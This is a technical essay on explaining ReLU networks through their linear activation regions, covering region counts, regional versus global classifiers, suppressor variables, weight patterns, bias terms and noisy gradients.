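| x2 − x1 > 0 (right-hand region) | 6 of 8 | 0.66 |
| x2 + 0.5·x1 > 1.25 | 7 of 8 | 0.61 |

The rule from the right-hand region misclassifies two points on the left, (−4,3) and (−1,0). It is still more accurate than logistic regression on the full set, as the largest region's classifier was for coats and pullovers. The third rule is more accurate than both, misclassifying only (4,3).

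No straight line classifies all eight points correctly. A linear score that did so would be negative at (0,3), because its value there is the average of its values at (4,3) and (−4,3), which both belong to class B. It would also be positive at (0,3), because that point lies between (0,2) and (0,5), which are midpoints of pairs from class A. These requirements contradict each other, so seven is the maximum. The network gets four more points right than logistic regression, but a better line could have got three of those, so only the fourth requires a bend in the boundary.

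Logistic regression does not find the third rule because log loss penalizes a mistake more the further the point is on the wrong side of the boundary. The third rule puts (4,3) far on the wrong side, and this mistake accounts for nearly a third of the rule's total loss. Logistic regression makes four mistakes, but they are all close to its boundary and add only 0.91 each to its loss. Its four correct answers are further from the boundary and add 0.13 each.

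Minimising the number of mistakes directly would avoid this problem, but is hard. Moving a line slightly usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so a fitting algorithm cannot use that number to determine which way to move the line. *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (2020) explains that the standard approach is therefore to minimise a convex loss instead. A convex loss, such as log loss, has no suboptimal local minima where the algorithm could get stuck.

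The resulting gap can be large even for data with no strange features. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) considered linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. They constructed a well-behaved distribution on which the best such classifier has an error rate of OPT, but the one with the lowest log loss has an error rate of at least the order of √OPT. If we ignore the constants, an achievable error rate of 1 per cent becomes 10 per cent. The distribution is a worst case, so we can't infer from it how large the gap is for clothing. They also show that one more fitting step, using the hinge loss familiar from support vector machines, gives a linear classifier with an error rate of the order of OPT, apart from logarithmic factors.

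Logistic regression may also have fallen short on coats and pullovers because of a penalty on large coefficients or early stopping. Either would lower its training accuracy, but Chu and colleagues do not say whether they used them. Like the choice of loss, both are part of how the global model is fitted and could be changed without dividing the images into regions.

### Performance inside and outside a region

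If a regional classifier captures a distinction that holds only locally, it should work well inside its region and poorly elsewhere. We can check this with the AUCs that Sudjianto and colleagues calculated inside each region and on the whole training set.

On the concentric rings, as expected, the classifiers had good AUCs inside the largest regions but chance-level AUCs overall. Each classifier approximates a short piece of the circular boundary with a straight line, and it ranks the classes the wrong way round on the opposite side of the circle. Here the network's advantage does depend on using different weights in different places.

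The home loans gave the opposite result. The largest region contains 2,303 borrowers, about 35 per cent of the training cases. Its classifier had an AUC of 0.791 inside the region and 0.834 on all training cases, close to the whole network's 0.848. Sudjianto and colleagues list 16 regions, and every region's classifier ranked borrowers better overall than inside its own region. For one region with 155 borrowers, the classifier's AUC was 0.579 inside the region and 0.823 overall.

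*ReLU Neural Network*, in the documentation of PiML, gives a similar example. PiML is a toolbox that incorporates much of Sudjianto and colleagues' software. The largest region in the example has 5,153 training cases, and the AUC is 0.584 inside that region and 0.735 overall. The documentation concludes that a simpler linear model may be good enough.

Sudjianto and colleagues call a classifier's extrapolation "extraordinary" when the classifier does poorly inside its region and well outside it. But a low AUC inside a region doesn't necessarily mean that the weights suit the region badly, because similar cases are also harder to rank.

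A simple model shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that there is one feature, that it is normally distributed in both classes with the same standard deviation σ, and that its true logistic regression coefficient is β. Then

AUC = Φ(βσ/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With β = 1, the AUC is 0.92 if σ is 2, 0.76 if σ is 1 and 0.64 if σ is 0.5. The coefficient is exactly right in all three cases, and only the spread of the feature changes. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* examines this relation in medical data, where researchers call the AUC the c-statistic. For a model that predicted death within 30 days from age alone, two versions of the formula gave 0.760 and 0.790, and the observed value was 0.759.

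Regions are defined by the features, so the cases in a region are usually more alike than those in the full data set. A model's AUC can be lower when the cases are more alike. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a comparison of studies in which the AUC of a heart disease model rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of the patients' ages.

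AUC can also differ between two groups because the coefficients fit one group better. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* found that a single test based on the change in AUC could not separate the two causes. In one scenario, the test showed a difference between two populations with similar predictor effects but a different mix of patients. In another, it failed to detect a real weakening of the effects because the second population was more varied.

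To separate the causes for a network, we should test different classifiers on the same cases. For the home loans, we should compare a region's own classifier with a global logistic regression on the borrowers in that region. The published figures allow one comparison on the same cases, between the 16 regional classifiers on the full training set. Their AUCs range from 0.761 to 0.834, so the classifiers are not interchangeable, but the one from the largest region ranks the whole population best.

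AUC also does not depend on the bias, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A regional classifier could rank all borrowers well and still need a different threshold outside its region. The calculation for coats and pullovers avoids this weakness by using accuracy, which depends on both the weights and the bias.

### Fitting one region separately

None of these studies fitted a logistic regression to the examples in one of the network's original regions and compared it with the network's own classifier there. Sudjianto and colleagues fitted new models only after merging regions. Cong and colleagues fitted a classifier to each leaf of a logistic model tree, but the leaves were not regions of a network.

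A simple experiment on the ordinary coat and pullover network would fit two logistic regressions to true labels, with the same penalty on large coefficients. The first would use the training images in the region with the most images, provided that it contains enough of both classes. The second would use a random sample of the same size from all 8,000 images. The experiment would then compare both sets of weights with the difference between the network's two class vectors in that region. It would also compare the accuracy of the two regressions, the network and the original global model on test images that fall in the region.

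We need the random sample to avoid mistaking noise for fine local detail. Fitting 785 numbers to a few hundred images tends to produce noisy weights, whichever images we choose.

If Chu and colleagues are right, the fit to the region should resemble the network's weights more closely than the fit to the random sample does, and it should classify the region's test images more accurately than the global model. If the two new fits look much the same, the detail in the network's weights probably comes from the shared layers or how training adjusts them. Accuracy matters as well as resemblance, because the network can only combine its eight first-layer images and may be unable to reproduce the weights that logistic regression finds.

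The eight-point network would pass a version of this test that omits the random sample, because a logistic regression refitted to the right-hand points gives weights proportional to the network's. But the eight points were chosen so that the two sides need opposite weights on x1.

For the constrained coat and pullover network, the experiment would test the divide-and-conquer interpretation directly. The new logistic regression would use 7,874 of the original 8,000 images. If its accuracy on them rose to about 89 per cent, the 126 omitted images must have been distorting the original fit. If it stayed near 85 per cent, setting those images aside would not explain why the network found a better linear classifier.

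## How many inputs share a region?

A region's weights explain a group of inputs only if several inputs fall in that region. In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, one region held nearly all the training images. The network that Sudjianto and colleagues trained on the FICO credit data had almost as many populated regions as training cases, so most of its regional explanations each cover only one person.

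We can work out how many examples share an explanation only from the number of regions that contain data. This number is easy to confuse with the number of regions that exist or the number of activation patterns we could write down.

### From possible patterns to populated regions

A network with N ReLUs has 2^N conceivable activation patterns, but some occur for no input and others only for inputs outside the allowed range. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives an example with two inputs that range from 0 to 1. One hidden unit receives (4/3)x1 − x2 and another receives x1 − x2 + 1/2. For the first unit to be on and the second off, x2 must be less than (4/3)x1 but at least x1 + 1/2, which requires x1 to be greater than 1.5. This pattern therefore occurs only outside that range. Pixel values in images are also limited to a fixed range.

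Published counts also depend on how researchers define a region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that each activation pattern that occurs has one activation region, but that some authors count only regions of full dimension. The eight-point network has three activation patterns but only two regions of full dimension, because the third pattern, with both units off, occurs only on the line x1 = 0.

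The three numbers can be far apart, as in Sudjianto and colleagues' network for the two concentric rings. It has two inputs and four hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, so there are 2^160 possible patterns, or about 10^48. They cite an upper bound of order k^(dL) on the number of regions, for d inputs and L hidden layers of width k. This bound grows exponentially with depth and the number of inputs, but only as a power of the width. For this network it gives 40^8, or about 7 trillion.

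Typical networks have far fewer regions than that. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, the boundary of each unit is a straight line. If m − 1 lines are already there, they cut a new line into m pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Starting from one region, m lines therefore produce

1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) = 1 + m(m + 1)/2

regions, provided that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. For 160 lines this is 12,881. With n inputs, the number is roughly m^n/n! when m is much larger than n.

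*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, argues that an average deep network has about as many regions as a network with one hidden layer and the same number of units. They prove that, for a network with N units and random weights and biases, the expected number of regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

(TN)^n / n!

if N is at least n. T is a constant that depends on the network's gradients and on how its biases are distributed. A deep network can exceed the one-layer count because the boundaries of its later units bend where they meet the boundaries of earlier ones. To produce very many regions, though, a typical unit has to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves. This takes large or carefully coordinated gradients, which Hanin and Rolnick consider unlikely at the start of training and hard to learn.

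By this rule, the network for the rings has about 13,000 regions, but its 1,600 training points fall in only 530 of them. The rule also fits the network that Chu and colleagues trained on 20,000 points in the plane. That network has 22 hidden units, and so 4.2 million possible patterns. The one-layer formula gives 254 regions, and the points fell in 266.

The theory is much less helpful for images. If a network has no more units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2^N, the number of possible combinations of unit states, so it excludes none of them. Chu and colleagues' clothing networks have 10 hidden units and 784 inputs. If the weight vectors of the eight first-layer units are linearly independent, all 256 combinations of their states occur somewhere in the input space, though perhaps only for impossible pixel values. Such a network therefore has between 256 and 1,024 regions, but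 the training images occupy far fewer.

### Counts in trained networks

The table gives the number of populated regions in networks from the two studies. The clothing networks and the networks for points in the plane come from Chu and colleagues, and the others come from Sudjianto and colleagues.

| Data | Hidden units | Inputs | Training examples | Populated regions | Examples per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
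| Points in the plane | 22 | 2 | 20,000 | 266 | 75 |
| Points in the plane, constrained | 22 | 2 | 20,000 | 41 | 488 |
| Boots and bags | 10 | 784 | 8,000 | 78 | 103 |
| Boots and bags, constrained | 10 | 784 | 8,000 | 3 | 2,667 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 784 | 8,000 | 23 | 348 |
| Coats and pullovers, constrained | 10 | 784 | 8,000 | 18 | 444 |
| Home loans | 10 | 55 | 6,568 | 62 | 106 |
| Oscillating wave | 160 | 1 | 1,600 | 64 | 25 |
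| Concentric rings | 160 | 2 | 1,600 | 530 | 3.0 |
| Boston house prices | 40 | 13 | 404 | 155 | 2.6 |
| FICO credit data | 160 | 35 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 1.1 |

The number of regions doesn't increase with the difficulty of the task. Boots and bags are easier to tell apart than coats and pullovers, but the ordinary network spread them over more than three times as many regions.

The regions differ greatly in size, which the averages do not show. In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, the three largest regions contain 7,934 of the 8,000 images, and the other 15 contain the remaining 66. On the home loans, the 16 largest regions contain 91 per cent of the borrowers. The average region contains 106 borrowers, but a borrower picked at random is in a region with about 1,000 others, because most borrowers are in large regions. The second figure is more useful for judging how widely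 explanations apply.

On the FICO data, at least 88 per cent of the training cases have a region to themselves, so no method of averaging helps. Giving each of the 7,423 regions one case leaves only about 470 over. Even if each of these went to a different region, more than 6,900 regions would still hold a single case.

If we remove one training case at random, there is at least an 88 per cent chance that its region then contains no training data. A new applicant from the same population should have about the same chance of falling in an unpopulated region, unless training has shaped the regions around the cases it used. OpenBox could still compute the exact weights for an applicant in such a region, but no earlier case would have the same explanation.

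### Larger image networks

Sattelberg and colleagues trained four networks on 60,000 of the 70,000 handwritten digits in MNIST and tested them on the rest. The simplest network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and the largest, ResNet-152, had 152 layers. They report that even in simple networks, fewer than 1 per cent of the images shared a region with another image, and they cite earlier work that found the same in other networks and data sets.

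A rough calculation shows why sharing becomes rare so quickly as the number of units grows. Suppose each unit has a 90 per cent probability of being in the same state for two images, independently of the other units. The probability that the images share a region is then 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, with 10 units and about 1 in 700,000 with 128. Real units are correlated, which makes sharing more likely than this, but each additional unit still gives two images another chance to differ.

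The same reasoning gives the number of regions on a straight line between two images. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's boundary is flat, so the line can cross it at most once. The line therefore crosses one boundary for each unit whose state differs between the two images. If 13 of the 128 units differ, the line passes through 14 regions. In a deeper network, a unit can switch on and off again along the line, so the number of differing units is only the minimum number of crossings. In Chu and colleagues' clothing networks, the eight first-layer units divide the line into at most nine pieces, and the two second-layer units divide each piece into at most three, so the line passes through at most 27 regions.

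According to earlier work that Sattelberg and colleagues cite, the number of regions along a line in an untrained network tends to grow in proportion to the number of ReLUs. This agrees with Gamba and colleagues' finding that paths between images crossed more regions in wider networks.

Images in different regions can still have similar weights. Sattelberg and colleagues grouped the regional weights for each of the ten digit scores into clusters and replaced the weights in each cluster with their average. The table shows the resulting accuracy on the test images. The convolutional network is small, and Inception-v3 is a standard large image network.

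| Clusters per digit score | 128 ReLUs | Convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| 1,000 | 95.1% | 95.9% | 97.0% | 89.8% |

For the simplest network, one average weight vector per digit was enough to classify 87 per cent of the images, so its thousands of regions had a good deal in common. For the two largest networks, one average per digit was little better than guessing, but ten per digit worked much better. The choice among the ten depends on the image, so it may itself carry information about the digit. Counting regions therefore exaggerates the number of different explanations in a network, by an amount that varies greatly between networks.

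### Regions with only one class

Sudjianto and colleagues report that 84.9 per cent of populated regions for the rings and 98.2 per cent for the FICO data contain examples of only one class. In the FICO data, that is about 7,290 regions. Each holds at least one case, so at most about 600 of the 7,900 cases are in regions with both defaults and non-defaults.

Chu and colleagues' claim that single-class regions capture the common features of the class is questionable, because the weights still describe a difference between two class scores. A feature common to all coats can have zero weight if it affects both scores equally.

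Even the sign of a weight can be misleading if a region has only one class. Suppose that we add another hidden unit to the eight-point network, so that its score becomes

f = x2 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − 1.5·ReLU(x2 − 4.5)

The new unit is on only for (4,5) and (−4,5), which now each have their own region. Both belong to class A, and their scores fall from 1 to 0.25, so the network still classifies all eight points correctly. But the weight on x2 in the new regions is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so according to the regional weights, a larger x2 counts against class A there, although it counted for class A everywhere in the original network. With any weight on x2 above −1 in these regions, the network would classify both points correctly.

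Training does favour some of these weights over others. When the training image is a coat, each step of gradient descent on the log loss shifts the weights of its bright pixels in favour of coats. If a region's weights could adjust freely to its own images, and those were all coats, the weights would come to resemble a weighted sum of the images. This is the best case for Chu and colleagues' interpretation. But the sum would include pixels that are just as bright in pullovers, so it would show what the coats look like rather than what distinguishes them from pullovers. In practice, regions share units, which limits how freely each region's weights can adjust.

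A direct test would compare the weights of single-class regions with the average image of their examples and with the difference between the two class averages. If the weights mainly capture common features, they should look more like the average image than the difference. Chu and colleagues did not make this comparison, and the constrained weights they displayed came from regions with both classes.

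The network's decision boundary can also cross a region that contains only one class. In the constrained network's region with 18 coats and no pullovers, the classifier labels 17 as coats and one as a pullover, an accuracy of 94.4 per cent. The boundary separates that coat from the others, but it doesn't correspond to any class difference in the region's data.

Some of the usual checks don't work in single-class regions. An AUC needs both a positive and a negative example, so Sudjianto and colleagues' software reports no AUC inside these regions. We also can't fit a new logistic regression there to see whether the network's weights are reasonable. If every example is a coat, raising the bias always lowers the log loss, so there is no best fit.

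### Regions with only one example

If a region contains only one example from the data, Chu and colleagues' guarantee of consistency within the region covers no other example. LIME run once on that example would be just as consistent, because it would produce only one explanation.

What remains is a guarantee about small changes to that example. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, give the distance from an input to the boundary of a hidden unit as

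|z| / ‖a‖

where z is the value that the unit receives and a is the gradient of z with respect to the input. The smallest of these distances over all hidden units shows how far the input can move in any direction before its explanation might change. In the original eight-point network, this distance is 1 for the point (1,2) and 4 for (4,5). A regional explanation would be more informative if it came with this distance and the number of training examples in the region.

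An image's distance from the nearest boundary does not reliably indicate how many other images share its region. With 784 pixels per image, 60,000 images are so sparse that one may be far from every boundary and still be the only image in its region.

### What changes the size of a region

In theory, doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of regions when there are two inputs, and the increase is steeper with more inputs. Many of these regions may be unnecessary. Sattelberg and colleagues show that separating a circle from a surrounding ring takes at least three units in some hidden layer, and they trained a network with exactly three. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions. The data in Sudjianto and colleagues' ring example fell in 530 regions, although their noisier data may have needed more than seven.

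The two credit networks show a similar contrast. The one with 10 units had 106 borrowers per region and the one with 160 had about one. They used different data, so width may not explain the whole difference.

Longer training seems to matter less. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two random training images. For a network with 60 units, their rule predicts about 1,800 regions per plane. The counts started close to the predicted values, fell slightly and then recovered. They stayed similar to their initial values even when the labels were random or corrupted, where more regions would be an advantage. But these planes extend to infinity, so the total could stay stable even if boundaries moved towards the data or away from them.

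Constraints on the weights can make populated regions much larger. When Chu and colleagues required non-negative, sparse weights, the number of populated regions fell from 78 to 3 for boots and bags, but only from 23 to 18 for coats and pullovers. Test accuracy hardly changed on either pair.

Wei and colleagues instead try to create more regions near the data, because they believe ordinary training creates too few. They add a penalty on the size of z, the value that each hidden unit receives. For each layer, the penalty is the length of the vector of these values divided by the number of values, averaged over a batch of examples. The penalty is strongest early in training and then fades, so that the final boundaries depend on the task.

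A smaller z does not always bring a boundary closer. Halving a first-layer unit's weights and bias halves both z and ‖a‖, so the boundary stays where it is. Wei and colleagues therefore assume in their argument that ‖a‖ is fixed. Still, they found that the penalty increased the number of regions in small networks trained on 500 random points in the plane. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the penalty improved accuracy early in training and left the final accuracy about the same or slightly higher. They counted regions exactly only on toy data, so the ImageNet results do not show how many photographs shared a region.

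Reversing the penalty would push boundaries away from the examples and enlarge their regions. The penalty should act on |z|/‖a‖ instead of z, to avoid rewarding larger weights alone. The accuracy lost would depend on how many bends the task needs. One region could hold nearly all the boot and bag images with almost no loss of accuracy, but a single region would fail on the rings, which no straight line can separate.

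## What a region's weights can and cannot show

A pixel's weight in a region is how much the score changes when that pixel gets brighter and all the others stay the same. It doesn't show whether the pixel tends to be brighter in coats than in pullovers, even if the region contains thousands of images from both classes. More detailed weights therefore don't necessarily describe more detailed differences between the classes.

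### Suppressor variables

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of the activity behind a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a small example of how this goes wrong. A signal s differs between two experimental conditions. One channel records the signal plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance:

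x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The best weights are (1,−1), because x1 − x2 is exactly s. The two weights are equally large, yet x2 contains no information about the condition. It helps the classifier only by cancelling the noise in x1. A feature like this is called a *suppressor variable*.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in x1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1. Given the example's means and covariances, adding x2 would raise the share of cases classified correctly from about 93 per cent with x1 alone to about 99 per cent.

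Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the weights for a general version of this example. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, and only x1 differs between the classes, then

w2 / w1 = −c·s1 / s2

The suppressor therefore has a weight of zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. In images, nearby pixels are usually strongly correlated. For example, the brightness of a pixel where coats have a zip depends on both the zip and the colour of the cloth. A pixel elsewhere on the chest shows the colour of the cloth, so a classifier could subtract its brightness from that of the first pixel to isolate the effect of the zip, even if coats and pullovers were equally light on average.

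Deletion tests, such as those Chu and colleagues used to compare OpenBox with LIME, do not reveal which features are suppressors. Wilming and colleagues calculate how much a classifier's squared error rises when they set one feature's weight to zero. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give an increase of 1.02 for x1 and 0.25 for the suppressor. Because the classifier uses the suppressor to reduce its error, a deletion test will count it as important.

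The right-hand region of the eight-point network also contains a suppressor. In that region, x2 equals x1 + 1 for class A and x1 − 1 for class B, while x1 takes the values 1 and 4 in both classes. The network subtracts x1 from x2, which gives +1 for class A and −1 for class B. Its regional weight on x1 is therefore as large in magnitude as its weight on x2, even though the classes do not differ in x1.

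Global linear models have the same problem, and Haufe and colleagues' examples are global models. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that for a linear model, gradients and two other common explanation methods reduce to the weight vector, so all three assign importance to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods on linear data with suppressors, where the researchers knew which features mattered, and many did poorly.

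Regional weights can contain suppressors that would not help a global model. In the eight-point example, x1 and x2 rise together on the right and move in opposite directions on the left, so they are uncorrelated over all eight points. Only a regional classifier can use x1 to cancel part of x2. The example only partly fits Chu and colleagues' claim, because the extra detail makes the network more accurate but does not reveal another feature in which the classes differ.

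Chu and colleagues could fairly reply that the relation between x1 and x2 differs between the classes, so someone who knows x2 does learn something about the class from x1. But readers who see a bright patch on a picture of weights will probably take it to mean that coats are brighter there, and the weights do not support that reading.

### Reporting the pattern beside the weights

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights into a *pattern*,

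a = Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry of a is the covariance between one feature and the classifier's score, so it shows whether the feature rises or falls with the score in the data. In the example with twice the weight on x2, the pattern is proportional to (1,0), which correctly picks out x1.

We can calculate the global model's pattern from all eight points and each regional classifier's pattern from the four points in its region. In the table, we scale each pattern so that its largest entry is 1.

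| Classifier | Weights on x1 and x2 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on all points | (0, 0.80) | (0, 1) |
| Right-hand region | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Left-hand region | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The three sets of weights differ on x1, but the patterns are identical. The difference in weights reflects how the features are used, not which features differ between the classes.

A pattern cannot replace the weights, because it can have large entries for features the network does not use. Suppose we add a feature x3 that always equals x2 and that the network ignores. Its weight is zero, but its pattern entry is as large as that of x2. A feature with a large weight and a pattern entry near zero is probably a suppressor, while one with a weight near zero and a large pattern entry merely accompanies something the network uses. Haufe and colleagues compare a surgeon, who needs the pattern to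 know which brain areas carry a function, with the designer of a brain–computer interface, who needs the weights to make accurate predictions.

Calculating a regional pattern requires only the covariance of each pixel with the score. With 400 images, the standard error of a weak correlation is about 0.05. But the covariance can't be calculated for a region with a single example, like most of those in the FICO network.

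*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the remedy to nonlinear classifiers with a method called PatternLocal. The method starts from a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, then calculates how each feature varies with that explanation's score across real examples, weighting examples near the input more heavily. It uses this score instead of the true labels to explain the model rather than the task.

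In their toy problem, the class is the sign of s1·s2, and the classifier sees

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The ideal score is s1·s2, where s1 = x1 − x3 and s2 = x2 + x3, and its gradient is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). For an input with s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the weights are (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x3 has the same weight as x1. Multiplying these weights by the covariance matrix of all the data gives (1, 2, 0), which reduces the entry for x3 to zero.

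Gjølbye and colleagues say that this works for any weighting that depends only on distance from the input, which seems to be a mistake. Their calculation uses the covariances of the whole population, but weighting by distance changes them. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples with substantial weight vary about equally in all directions, so the covariance matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity and the pattern is nearly proportional to the weights. If d has a variance of 1 and the weighting is a normal curve, x3 gets 29 per cent of the importance of x1 when the curve's standard deviation is 1, and 54 per cent when it is 0.5. A neighbourhood has to be wide enough to show how the noise is correlated, and the same is probably true of a region.

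It is less clear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) argue that Haufe and colleagues' examples are special cases with a weak signal. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in a resting patient's brain, divided the recordings into two invented conditions, and added an artificial signal to one condition at some of the electrodes. Two kinds of linear classifier gave high weights to electrodes without the signal only when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and even then those electrodes rarely ranked near the top.

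This reassurance depends on the classifier. For the best linear classifier in Haufe and colleagues' second example, making the class difference ten times as large would not change the 1 to 2 ratio of the weights. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used support vector machines and a related method, which favour small weights and probably stop subtracting noise once the signal alone separates the classes. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also admit that the strength of the signal is hard to judge in a real problem.

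They found that the support vector machine's weights were more reliable as a coarse map than as a fine one. The similarity between the weights and the added signal was 0.66 for individual time points and 0.84 after they averaged the sizes of the weights for each electrode.

### The missing bias

A picture of regional weights shows one number per pixel and leaves out the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that no choice of numbers can fully make up for this. They define two desirable properties of saliency maps, which assign one number to each feature. A map has *weak dependence* if it depends only on the weights and bias of the input's region, and so is the same for every input in that region. It has *completeness* if the network's output can be computed from the map and the input. Completeness is usually achieved by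 choosing numbers that add up to the output, but the definition allows any rule for computing the output.

The proof that no map has both properties in general takes four steps.

1. With D features, a regional classifier has D weights and a bias, which makes D + 1 numbers, while the map has only D.
2. Two different regional classifiers must therefore share a map.
3. If the map is complete, the map and the input determine the output, so the two classifiers give the same output for every input in the region.
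4. Two linear functions that agree throughout a region have the same weights and bias, which contradicts the assumption that the classifiers are different.

(Step 2 needs the map to change continuously with the weights and bias, an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret do not state. Otherwise we could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits. But nobody could read such a map.)

Two functions of a single feature show the problem:

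f(x) = x + ReLU(x − 1)

g(x) = x + ReLU(x − 2)

The functions f and g each have two linear pieces. When x is above 2, f is 2x − 1 and g is 2x − 2, so both have a weight of 2. At x = 3 their outputs are 5 and 4, but we can't tell f from g by the weight alone. A map whose values add up to the output would have to show 5 for f at x = 3 and 7 at x = 4, although both inputs lie in the same region.

Integrated gradients, a popular method, is designed to satisfy completeness. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, and multiplies the average by the distance moved in each feature. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it to a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1 and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0,0), x1 and x2 contribute 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4,4). The more important feature changes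 from x2 to x1, although both points lie in the region where x1 has three times the weight of x2.

The bias matters most in regions with one class. The modified eight-point network, which had an extra hidden unit, put the point (4,5) in a region of its own, where the weights are (−1, −0.5) and the bias is 6.75. The features contribute −4 and −2.5, so both count against class A. Only the bias brings the score up to 0.25, so a picture of the weights would not show the reason for the decision.

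Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give the biases scores of their own. They first show that if a ReLU network has no biases, its output is exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and a function that scales like this has no constant left over. They then treat every bias in an ordinary network as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. This gives

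f(x) = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)·x_i + Σ_j (∂f/∂b_j)·b_j

where b_j is the bias of unit j. They call the two sets of terms together the *full gradient*. For the function f above at x = 3, the feature contributes 2·3 = 6 and the hidden unit's bias contributes −1, for a total of 5. The bias terms are constant within a region and add up to the bias of the regional classifier, so the full gradient has both properties. It escapes the proof because it has more numbers than there are features.

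Displaying all those numbers brings the problem back. To make one picture for a convolutional network, Srinivas and Fleuret rescale each layer's terms and add them up, and they acknowledge that the result is again an ordinary saliency map with its limitations. The best rescaling depends on the task. Taking absolute values worked well for photographs but poorly for finding the pixels that distinguish an 8 from a 3, because the sign matters there.

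For comparing classes, there is a simpler reply. Two inputs x and x′ in the same region have the same bias, so it cancels:

f(x) − f(x′) = w·(x − x′)

The weights fully explain why a coat scores higher than a pullover in the same region. To explain a single image's score, we also need the regional bias, which we can print below the picture. The bias depends on which pixel value we count as zero. Subtracting the average brightness from every pixel, for example, changes the bias but not the weights, so biases from different studies may not be comparable.

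### Why regional weights look noisy

The ordinary coat and pullover network had cluttered weights, and pictures of gradients from larger networks often look like static. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2019) describes three existing explanations. The first is that the clutter is faithful, because the network does base its decisions on scattered pixels. The second is that the gradient jumps between regions in ways that mean nothing. The third is saturation, in which the score has levelled off at the input, so an important feature has little or no weight.

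Under all three explanations, a region's weights give the exact slope of the score at the input, but that slope may hold only for tiny changes. For example, a score might rise by 2 for each unit of x, with an added zigzag of height 0.01 whose slopes are +10 and −10. The regional weight is 12 or −8, depending on which side of a tooth the input lies on, but the average slope over any useful distance is close to 2.

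A single ReLU can produce saturation. Srinivas and Fleuret use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the weight on x is zero, even though x is the only feature and setting it to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Saturation explains why a coat's collar might be missing from its weights. It doesn't explain why scattered pixels appear there, though they stand out more when the important weights are small.

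In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) provide the main theoretical support for the idea that jumps in the gradient can be meaningless. They studied networks with a single input, 200 ReLUs per layer and random weights, and calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually with the input, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

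Their explanation relies on counting routes through the network. A gradient is the sum of the contributions of all routes whose units are on. Suppose that half the units in each layer are on for any input, and that a quarter are on for both of two inputs. Only half the units that are on for one input are then on for the other. Each extra layer halves the fraction of routes that the two inputs share, so with L layers the correlation between their gradients is

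1 / 2^L

The correlation is a quarter for two layers and less than one ten-millionth for 24. Skip connections slow the decline considerably, because part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. If the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers.

The result applies to networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, and the clusters that Sattelberg and colleagues found suggest that it does, since ten average weight vectors per digit preserved much of the accuracy of a 152-layer network. That network has skip connections, though, so it would have had less shattering to begin with. Depth is unlikely to have caused the clutter in Chu and colleagues' clothing networks, which have only two hidden layers.

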